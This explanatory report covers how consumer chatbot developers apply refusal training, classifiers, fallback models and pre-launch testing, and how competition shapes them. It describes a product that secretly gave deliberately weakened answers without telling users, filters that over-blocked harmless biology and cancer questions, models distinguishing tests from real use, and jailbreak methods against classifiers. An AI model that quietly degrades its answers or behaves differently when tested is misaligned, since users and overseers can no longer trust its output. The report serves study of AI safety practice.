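# Safety mitigations in consumer chatbot releases and the effect of competition

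## What a chatbot release involves

A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI product open to the general public. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and its main rivals are Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok. Before a company releases a new chatbot, or a new model in an existing one, it decides which requests the chatbot should decline, how long to test it and who gets it first. Measures that reduce harm from a chatbot are called mitigations, or safeguards. They all require some sacrifice from the company, and critics of the industry have argued for years that companies under pressure from rivals will sacrifice less than they otherwise would.

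### The model and the product around it

Every chatbot runs on a model, a computer program that has learned from examples how to answer a question or continue a text. To build one, developers first collect and clean a very large body of text. The model acquires broad knowledge from that text during pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

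Most people use a model only as part of a larger system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses OpenAI's products to illustrate the difference. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The company also writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before every conversation and is not normally visible to users, and adds filters that check inputs and outputs. Account rules determine who may sign up, from what age and on which plan. The interface determines what users can do with an answer and how they can report a bad one.

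The same model can be safer in one product than in another. A software firm that pays to use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the firm's own programs send requests to the model, may write a different system prompt and leave out the age rules that apply in the developer's own app. Developers have the least control over open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. Users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

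Small product choices, such as a friendlier tone that a product team might want for commercial reasons, can also affect safety. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

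Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside inspectors should examine more than the model, because risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and corporate governance. They add that companies keep adjusting models and the surrounding software while users change their habits, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A company can therefore weaken its safeguards without changing the model, by loosening a filter or rewriting a system prompt, and a test of the model alone would miss this.

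### Where mitigations enter

Safety mitigations can begin in training. Developers can remove dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, from the training data, though sorting that much text is expensive and error-prone. Later they apply refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests or answer them only in a safe form. They also collect tricks that get past the refusals and train the model to resist them. This work is never quite finished, and researchers have defeated refusals just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

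A release also includes software around the model, such as classifiers. A classifier labels requests or replies as risky, so that the system can block them or pass them to a fallback model, a less capable one that answers instead. It can miss a harmful request (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Because most requests are harmless, false positives add up quickly. Suppose 100 messages in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 harmless messages, which is about 99% of all the messages it flags. A stricter setting catches more misuse but also flags more harmless messages.

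Companies test a chatbot before launch and often continue afterward. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave so that the company can fix the faults. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a test that finds no problems harder to trust. Around the time of release, developers usually publish their findings in a system card (sometimes called a model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and mitigations.

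Restricting access to a model is itself a safety mitigation. In a staged deployment, the company opens a model to successively larger groups and checks for problems between stages. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, 2026, it initially restricted the model to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Companies also restrict access for commercial reasons, and outsiders may not be able to tell which kind of restriction they are seeing. Three weeks before the Carbon announcement, Google had cut free Gemini accounts back to its lightest model, Flash-Lite, and gave no reason on its help pages.

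After launch, companies watch for misuse, close accounts and revise the system. They describe some of these changes in release notes, the public log of changes to a product. A silent update changes a chatbot's behaviour without public disclosure. Because each of these safety measures fails in some cases, developers use several together, an approach engineers call defence in depth, and the costs add up.

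### ChatGPT and the start of the mass market

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". The release already included most of the measures above in simple form. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said that it had trained the model to refuse inappropriate requests but that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". A separate classifier, the Moderation API, warned about or blocked some unsafe content, and the company expected false negatives and false positives "for now". It asked users to report both, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. OpenAI also wrote that training the model to be more cautious caused it to decline questions it could answer correctly.

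OpenAI called this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and applying the lessons to the next one. The argument for it is that some faults appear only in real use, and the objection is that the public then does part of the testing. That objection is stronger when more people use the system, and OpenAI badly underestimated how many would use ChatGPT. According to an account that Willison (2023) quoted, many employees, including some in safety functions, did not notice that ChatGPT had launched. Staff who did know bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million within five days. The investment bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

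OpenAI had chosen ChatGPT's safeguards for a small experiment, but they ended up serving a mass market. Competition also appears to have played a part in the launch. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI had heard in autumn 2022 that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to release one within weeks.

Google had technology comparable to ChatGPT's but had held it back from the public. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. A month later the paper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to speed up its reviews of AI products and "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing them. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, gave it first to selected testers, and opened a public waiting list in the United States and Britain on March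 21. It renamed Bard Gemini a year later. The presentation is very direct evidence that a rival's launch changed Google's intentions. It does not establish whether Google went on to drop any tests or safeguards, and Google did release Bard in stages.

The market is now much larger than it was for either company then. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, but a monthly count is a looser measure because it includes people who open the app only once in a month.

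### How the companies earn money

The cost of a mitigation depends on where a company's revenue comes from. OpenAI has the most varied sources of revenue. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, business products and API fees, with advertising helping to pay for a free tier. Over 100 million people pay for ChatGPT through personal or business plans, and the company brings in about $10 billion a quarter. Advertising is still a small part of that. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ad revenue, projected from recent sales to a full year, was $2 billion before the 2026 holiday season and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday.

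Spread over the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who do not pay, $2 billion comes to less than $2 a person a year, while a subscriber to the $20-a-month Plus plan brings in $240. If an extra check uses a little more computing on every message, the added cost is trivial for a subscriber but may not be for a free user. However, a subscriber who keeps meeting refusals can cancel, which would cost the company much more than the check.

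Anthropic depends much less on the general public. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for each unit of text its models process, though it also sells "Pro" and "Max" subscriptions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Each refused request therefore loses Anthropic a small sale, and a business whose legitimate work keeps setting off a classifier may take a large account elsewhere. The same customer may also pay for reliability, so commercial pressure can favor stronger mitigations as well as weaker ones.

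Google's chatbot is still a sideline in accounting terms. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $82.0 billion came from advertising, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Alphabet publishes no revenue figure for the Gemini app. Paid AI plans bring in some money, and TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) lists them among the reasons for growth in subscriptions. Dosi's *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind job advertisement points to future advertising based on users' conversations. Google can afford to run a chatbot at a loss for longer than a company with little else to sell. But it also has a search business to defend, and AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, has been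 earning less than ordinary search, according to Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%*.

Meta offers its assistant free inside apps funded by advertising, so it mainly stands to lose users' attention. Microsoft sells Copilot largely as part of its office software, and xAI sells subscriptions to Grok.

### Four kinds of cost

Safety mitigations have four kinds of drawbacks. The first is that a chatbot may refuse harmless questions or answer them too cautiously to be of much use. This affects users first, then the company when they complain or leave.

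Safety mitigations also require computing, since every classifier has to run, often on each message and again on each reply. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That total includes training and ordinary service, so it doesn't show how much safety mitigations cost, but it does show that computing is the resource these companies are least able to waste.

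Safety work also takes time. Testing a finished model and fixing the problems found can delay its release. OpenAI spent roughly six months on this work for GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Safety concerns can also delay training. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns.

The fourth, lost use, is what a company gives up when it excludes certain people or purposes altogether. Such access rules can lose the company a customer, rather than the single answer lost to a refusal. A model open only to selected testers earns little, a minimum age excludes some potential customers, and account bans sometimes catch researchers who were studying misuse to prevent it.

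These figures don't include the money a safeguard can save. A safeguard that prevents a lawsuit or a scandal may pay for itself, in which case a company would want it whether or not it had rivals. Bengio and colleagues point out that many harms from AI fall on outsiders, such as the victims of fake intimate images, so companies have too little reason to prevent them. A monopolist would have the same weak incentive. Poor safeguards in a chatbot are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that competition is the cause.

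If competition adds to these burdens, it probably does so mainly through delays and lost use. A company alone in its market that delays a release by a month mostly postpones its income, but if it has a close rival, it may lose customers for good. Bengio and colleagues write that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and researchers have used formal models of technology races to work out when that should lead to less safety. Whether this happens in practice depends on whether a company with a close rival accepts fewer refusals, less computing for mitigations, shorter delays or less lost use than it would if it had the market to itself.

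## Refusals, filters and fallback models, and what they cost

Refusal training adds little to the cost of each later answer, but changing what the model has learned requires retraining it. A classifier, or filter, uses computing power in every conversation, but the company can retune or replace it within weeks. Many chatbots use both, and either will sometimes turn away people who meant no harm.

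### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training starts from a written policy. The developer sorts risky requests into categories, such as illegal activity, sexual content and private data, and specifies what an acceptable answer may contain for each. For early chatbots, people then wrote sample answers and rated the model's attempts. OpenAI used a more automated method, deliberative alignment, for o1 and o3, which reason in writing before they answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of this method.

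The developer first attaches the relevant policy to each of a set of risky prompts and has a model consult the policy before answering. A second model checks the answers against the policy and discards the unsafe ones. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the new model to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correctly complying or refusing on many more prompts.

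Training a model to either comply or refuse works well on openly malicious requests, but the decision depends on what the user seems to intend, and wording can hide the user's real intent. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts asking for the same electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was slightly blunter. OpenAI points out in *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025), its summary for general readers, that the person asking may be preparing a July 4 display or building explosives. A model that can only comply or refuse will sometimes help people with harmful aims and sometimes refuse people with legitimate ones.

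### From refusals to safe completions

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI switched to a training method called safe completion, which bases rewards on the model's answer instead of the user's request. The model learns to answer harmless questions fully and to discuss restricted topics only in general terms, without usable detail. If even a partial answer would be unsafe, it learns to decline, give a reason and suggest an alternative.

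During reinforcement learning, two scoring models grade each response between 0 and 1. The safety score, *s*, is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a serious violation and something in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score, *h*, measures how well the response does what the user asked or, failing that, how useful its explanation and alternatives are. The reward, *r*, is the product of the two:

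*r* = *h* × *s*

Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. Suppose, with invented scores, that a user asks a question whose detailed answer would be dangerous. The detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. An overview without the dangerous details scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model toward the overview, whereas a scheme that rewarded only correct refusals would have favored the flat refusal.

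OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The old rule had the model refuse anything that closely resembled advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new rule has it refuse answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model may outline the methods car thieves commonly use, but may not give directions that a thief could follow. If the user states a harmful aim, it should refuse even the outline.

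Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training, using two versions of one model that were otherwise the same. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. Automated graders rated the safe-completion version safer on ambiguous requests, about equally safe on the rest, and more helpful on every type of request. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version in 30%. The safe-completion version did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, although the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

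Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how OpenAI measured it. On openly malicious prompts, the score rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but that scale gives a flat refusal the lowest mark and adds a point for safety advice, so a politer refusal would have raised the score. The gain was small on harmless prompts, which matter more to most users.

The new training also seems to make the remaining unsafe answers less harmful. Of the unsafe answers that GPT-5's reasoning version gave on dangerous biology, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

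### What the training costs in ability

The idea that safety training makes a model less able goes back to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2022 its developers at OpenAI found that training on human feedback made the model better at following instructions but worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original training text back in. The loss came from human-feedback training as a whole, on a model far weaker than today's, so it is a poor guide to the drawbacks of refusals today.

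The controlled experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives a more recent estimate for biology. They tested the two versions on 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some harmless ones that looked dangerous. The version trained to refuse was no safer than the other, and its safe answers scored about half a point lower for helpfulness on the four-point scale.

Developers now also limit some abilities on purpose. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, it limited gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language model architectures. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is roughly level with its Opus 5.5 model in those areas and that its ability to carry out coding tasks did not suffer. If so, developers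 can now hold back particular skills without much damage to related ones, whereas InstructGPT's alignment tax was not confined to chosen skills.

### Classifiers on requests and replies

An input classifier checks a request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the reply as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. The second check is useful because a request that looks harmless may still lead to a dangerous answer.

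Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, combined the two. Their "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about which content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to allow and which to block. Developers use the rules to generate artificial conversations, then train the classifiers on them. The company can change what the filter blocks by rewriting the rules, generating new conversations and retraining the classifiers, without changing the chatbot's own model.

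*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system added 23% to the computing required and refused 0.38% of real traffic, and that both problems limited its practical use. That rate amounts to 3,800 refusals per million requests, presumably nearly all to people with no interest in weapons.

Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, built the successor in three steps. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that evaluates each reply together with the request behind it. This closed a gap that attackers had used, because some replies look harmless without the request. It also increased the computation needed by half, because a larger classifier now had to process the replies.

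They then arranged the classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier that needed little compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one, which made the decision. A false alarm at the first stage led only to a second check, so the small classifier could be oversensitive without annoying users.

The last step made the first stage require almost no extra computation. As a chatbot's model generates text, it produces internal numbers, called activations, that represent what it is processing. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to recognise harmful content. In their example for an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate model. They averaged the probe's scores over neighboring tokens so that one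 odd word would not trigger it. In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

| Design | Computing (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
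| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The older system in this table is a later implementation than the one from 2025, and its refusal rate had already fallen from 0.38% to 0.073%. Most of the reduction in refusals therefore came before the new design. The final version refuses slightly more often than the two before it. Its main advantage is that it needs about one-eighth as much computing as the cascade.

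Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden test questions. The older system had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, so the new one is probably stronger, but a rate based on a single success is very uncertain. Experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

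### The computing bill

If the older system in the table added about 23% to computing, as the original did, the final one adds less than 1%. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a higher figure for classifiers in service, putting the cost of the company's bioweapons classifiers at "close to 5% of total inference costs" for some models. Inference means running a finished model to answer users. Both figures can be right, because the same classifier makes up a larger share of the total cost when the model it screens is cheaper to run.

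Suppose, for illustration, that half of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went on inference. Classifiers would then have cost about $220 million over those six months at 5% of inference spending, or about $45 million at 1%.

Amodei writes that the classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins and that some other companies have not adopted any. He worries about a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company can save money by removing its classifiers even though all would be better off if everyone kept them. Cheaper designs weaken that incentive, because a company that saves 1% of its serving costs by dropping a filter gains little compared with the risk of a disaster. But lower computing costs don't help customers who run into refusals, and those refusals may be a stronger reason to loosen a filter than the savings are.

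### One request through Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with stricter filters. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient to release such a model publicly, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Without the new filters, Anthropic would probably not have released the model to the public.

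When Fable 5 launched, a Business Insider reporter asked it some simple questions about cancer, including how misinformation about the disease spreads online. The chatbot switched to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, and told the reporter so (Business Insider, *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026). Anthropic's classifiers check whether a request concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (the use of Claude's answers to train a competing model). If it does, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8 instead of letting Fable 5 respond.

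The filter was working as intended when it caught this harmless question. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it had set Fable 5 to fall back to Opus 4.8 on "most requests related to biology and chemistry", and argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was a far better experience than a refusal. The two models would probably have given about equally useful answers to a general question about cancer, but someone designing a drug would have lost more from the switch.

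Software firms using Fable 5 through the API, by contrast, got a refusal and no answer when a request was flagged, unless they had set up a fallback themselves. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version, Anthropic still asks API customers to configure a fallback. iTnews reported at launch that it was unclear whether customers would pay Fable 5's higher price for an answer that came from Opus 4.8.

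Anthropic said the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but they made the model far less useful to biologists than to users who never asked about science. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gathers results from several organisations that tried to test the model. Vals AI, a testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When Vals counted those questions as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, which ranked 94th. Its overall score across all subjects fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

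The filters also affected longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step work, they intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching models midway. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, although those tasks may have been harder.

For the next version, Anthropic published scores for the same model under two sets of safeguards, which allowed a cleaner measurement. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, the public version scored 55.8% and the version for vetted users scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The filters therefore seem to have lowered the score on a test of ordinary professional skills by about five percentage points, even though Opus models took over the blocked tasks.

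Fable 5's filters intervened far more often than the Constitutional Classifiers of a few months earlier, which refused 0.05% of traffic. Part of the difference comes from counting sessions rather than requests, since a session can contain many requests. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of setting off a filter, a session of 20 requests would have a chance of about 1%. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to scope, since the earlier classifiers screened for help with weapons, while Fable 5's covered most of biology and chemistry and much of computer security. Better engineering can make a filter more accurate, but a company that blocks a whole subject will also block harmless questions about it.

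### What a stricter filter costs

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless sessions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and that a filter triggers in 4% of all sessions and catches 95 of the 100 malicious ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 39,905 | 40,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 959,995 | 960,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

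The filter catches 95% of the malicious sessions, but 99.8% of the sessions it flags are harmless. If the developer cut flags by 55% and still caught the same 95 malicious sessions, 18,000 flags would remain, of which 17,905 would be false. Users would notice the improvement, but more than 99% of flags would still be false.

A developer deciding how strict to make a filter needs to know how many more harmless sessions it will flag for each extra malicious one it catches. A narrower filter might flag 18,000 sessions and catch 90 of the malicious ones. The filter in the table would catch five more malicious sessions and flag 21,995 more harmless ones, or about 4,400 for each extra catch. If one of those five sessions could lead to a serious attack and a flag only means a somewhat weaker answer, the stricter setting may well be justified. It is much harder to justify if every flag means no answer,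 so a good fallback model allows a company to use a broader filter.

The 95% catch rate also overstates the protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. Companies therefore look for patterns across many requests as well. Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days for this purpose, and said the data would also help it reduce false positives.

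ARC Prize Foundation, which runs well-known tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because the 30-day storage rule would have meant handing over its private questions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible customers use the model without this storage.

### Launching early and refining later

Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the first filters conservatively to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the company set the classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic had also moved staff from other teams in the month before release, doubling the number of people working on the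 problem.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the model "by weeks or months". It avoided that delay for everyone by giving some users worse service, which mostly affected biologists and security researchers.

The first change to Fable 5's safeguards after launch made them stricter. Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify some software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government put export controls on it. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. It said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The new classifier flagged harmless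 requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The filters later became less intrusive. Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules to describe exempt harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. On August 7 it reported that the update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Questions about symptoms or lab results then usually reached Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model.

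With Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity filter intervened about 60% less often per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Together, these figures suggest that for every 100 cybersecurity blocks under the older filter, about 16 remained by November. For every 100 biology blocks at launch, about 9 remained. These are rough estimates because Anthropic measured different products at different times.

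Blocks fell both because the filters made fewer mistakes and because Anthropic decided to permit more. Fable 5.1 let users search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's filters had blocked, but still did not let them write programs that exploit those vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. It had commissioned outside tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter and reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

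If robustness did hold up, most of the blocks at launch were unnecessary, and Anthropic could have avoided them with a few more months of work. In that case, launching early made the product worse for customers, but the danger to the public would have been greater if Anthropic had launched just as early with a narrow, poorly tested filter. A faster release is therefore not always less cautious. A company in a hurry can make its filters crude and strict, or it can make them weak, and competition is more worrying if it leads to weak filters.

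Anthropic said it moved quickly to benefit users, but commercial motives are also plausible. The release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The strict filters drew complaints. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, said the restrictions would hinder work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

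The angriest complaints were about a safeguard that users could not see. Anthropic disclosed in its 319-page system card that when Fable 5 detected certain work on developing advanced AI, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026) that he found the visible filters frustrating but consistent with the company's views. He called the hidden safeguard "appalling".

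Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and apologised. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In a statement that frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company said it had hidden the safeguards because users can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, which allowed Anthropic "to ship quickly with very few false positives". In this case, the wish to launch soon without annoying many users did weaken something of value, because customers could not tell whether they were getting the model's best answer.

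## Testing before launch and the time it takes

Anthropic released Fable 5 sooner by accepting cruder filters. A company can also save time by testing less, which customers are much less likely to notice than cruder filters. Most testing comes late in a model's development, so if training overruns and the launch date doesn't change, testers have less time.

### What developers test

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested updated ChatGPT models in spring 2025. Automated evaluations scored a model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, general chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to it at length, which they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations measured whether it would produce disallowed content for a malicious user, and how it answered people who asked about suicide or their health. A bad safety result could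 block a launch. OpenAI also tested for made-up facts and deception, but used those tests mostly to track progress.

For its most capable models, OpenAI added red-teaming and tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The last step was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new model and compared their ratings and usage habits with everyone else's.

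Unlike tests for disallowed content, which measure how a model responds to requests, tests for dangerous capabilities measure what it could do if its refusals failed. Developers therefore often have to remove the refusals first. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could handle text, speech and images, OpenAI trained a research-only version that answered risky biology questions without refusing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that the company then randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, the ordinary model or the research version. For the hacking tests, which were simpler to run, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 competition puzzles and ten attempts at each. It solved 19% of those at high-school level and almost none of the harder ones.

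### Why finding faults takes time

A company can run an automated evaluation in hours, but when it finds a fault, someone has to fix the model and test it again. Outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o in four phases. Ten people tried early versions, 30 tried versions with the first mitigations, and 65 tried improved versions. In the last phase, 65 people used near-final versions in the phone app, as a customer would. The rate at which GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a person by voice rose from 83% in the early model to 98% in the released one.

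Studies with human subjects have a minimum length. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 participants to find out whether GPT-4o's voice could change people's political opinions. It surveyed them again a week later to see whether the effect had lasted, and more staff would not have shortened that wait.

Testers also need time to find a new model's faults. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that people testing GPT-4 found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) repeated this detail.

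Rare faults are hard to find for a statistical reason. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* randomly chosen conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, testers need about 3/*p* conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. For a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations, that is about 300,000 conversations, which would take a hundred testers 60 days at 50 conversations each per day. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation in the first week after release, the fault would appear about 12,000 times. Skilled red-teamers are much better than random sampling at finding the faults they think to look for, but they have no such advantage with other faults.

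### GPT-4 and the forecast about its launch date

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Between those dates it released ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI spent the six months before GPT-4's launch on safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvement, and had begun some safety tests before then on earlier versions of the model.

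OpenAI gave the race among AI developers as one reason for taking so long. It worried about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", the spread of bad norms and faster progress toward powerful AI, which it called "acceleration risk". To estimate how the launch might add to that risk, it recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them what would happen if it changed the timing, the publicity or how it sold the model.

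The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months or launching it more quietly would reduce acceleration. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It noted that quiet launches had limited effect when a model offered new abilities that anyone could use, but in its discussion of acceleration it gave no figures from the forecasts and no reason for rejecting the delay. In a separate assessment, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand for competing products there.

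The forecast is unusual because OpenAI was publishing evidence that its own launch date would make rivals hurry. According to the forecast, waiting would also reduce the pressure on rivals, a benefit separate from finding faults. Most of that benefit would go to other people, while OpenAI would bear the whole loss from launching months later. A company acting in its own interest would therefore wait less time than the forecasters recommended, even if it believed them.

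Six months of testing also left gaps. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, early access to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money and computers without human help. ARC found the model ineffective at this, but it had tested only earlier versions, and OpenAI had not let it train them further for the task. The released version could take in longer texts and solve problems better, which removed limits that had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to repeat the tests on the final model to reach a reliable judgment.

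### GPT-4o: the record of a compressed launch

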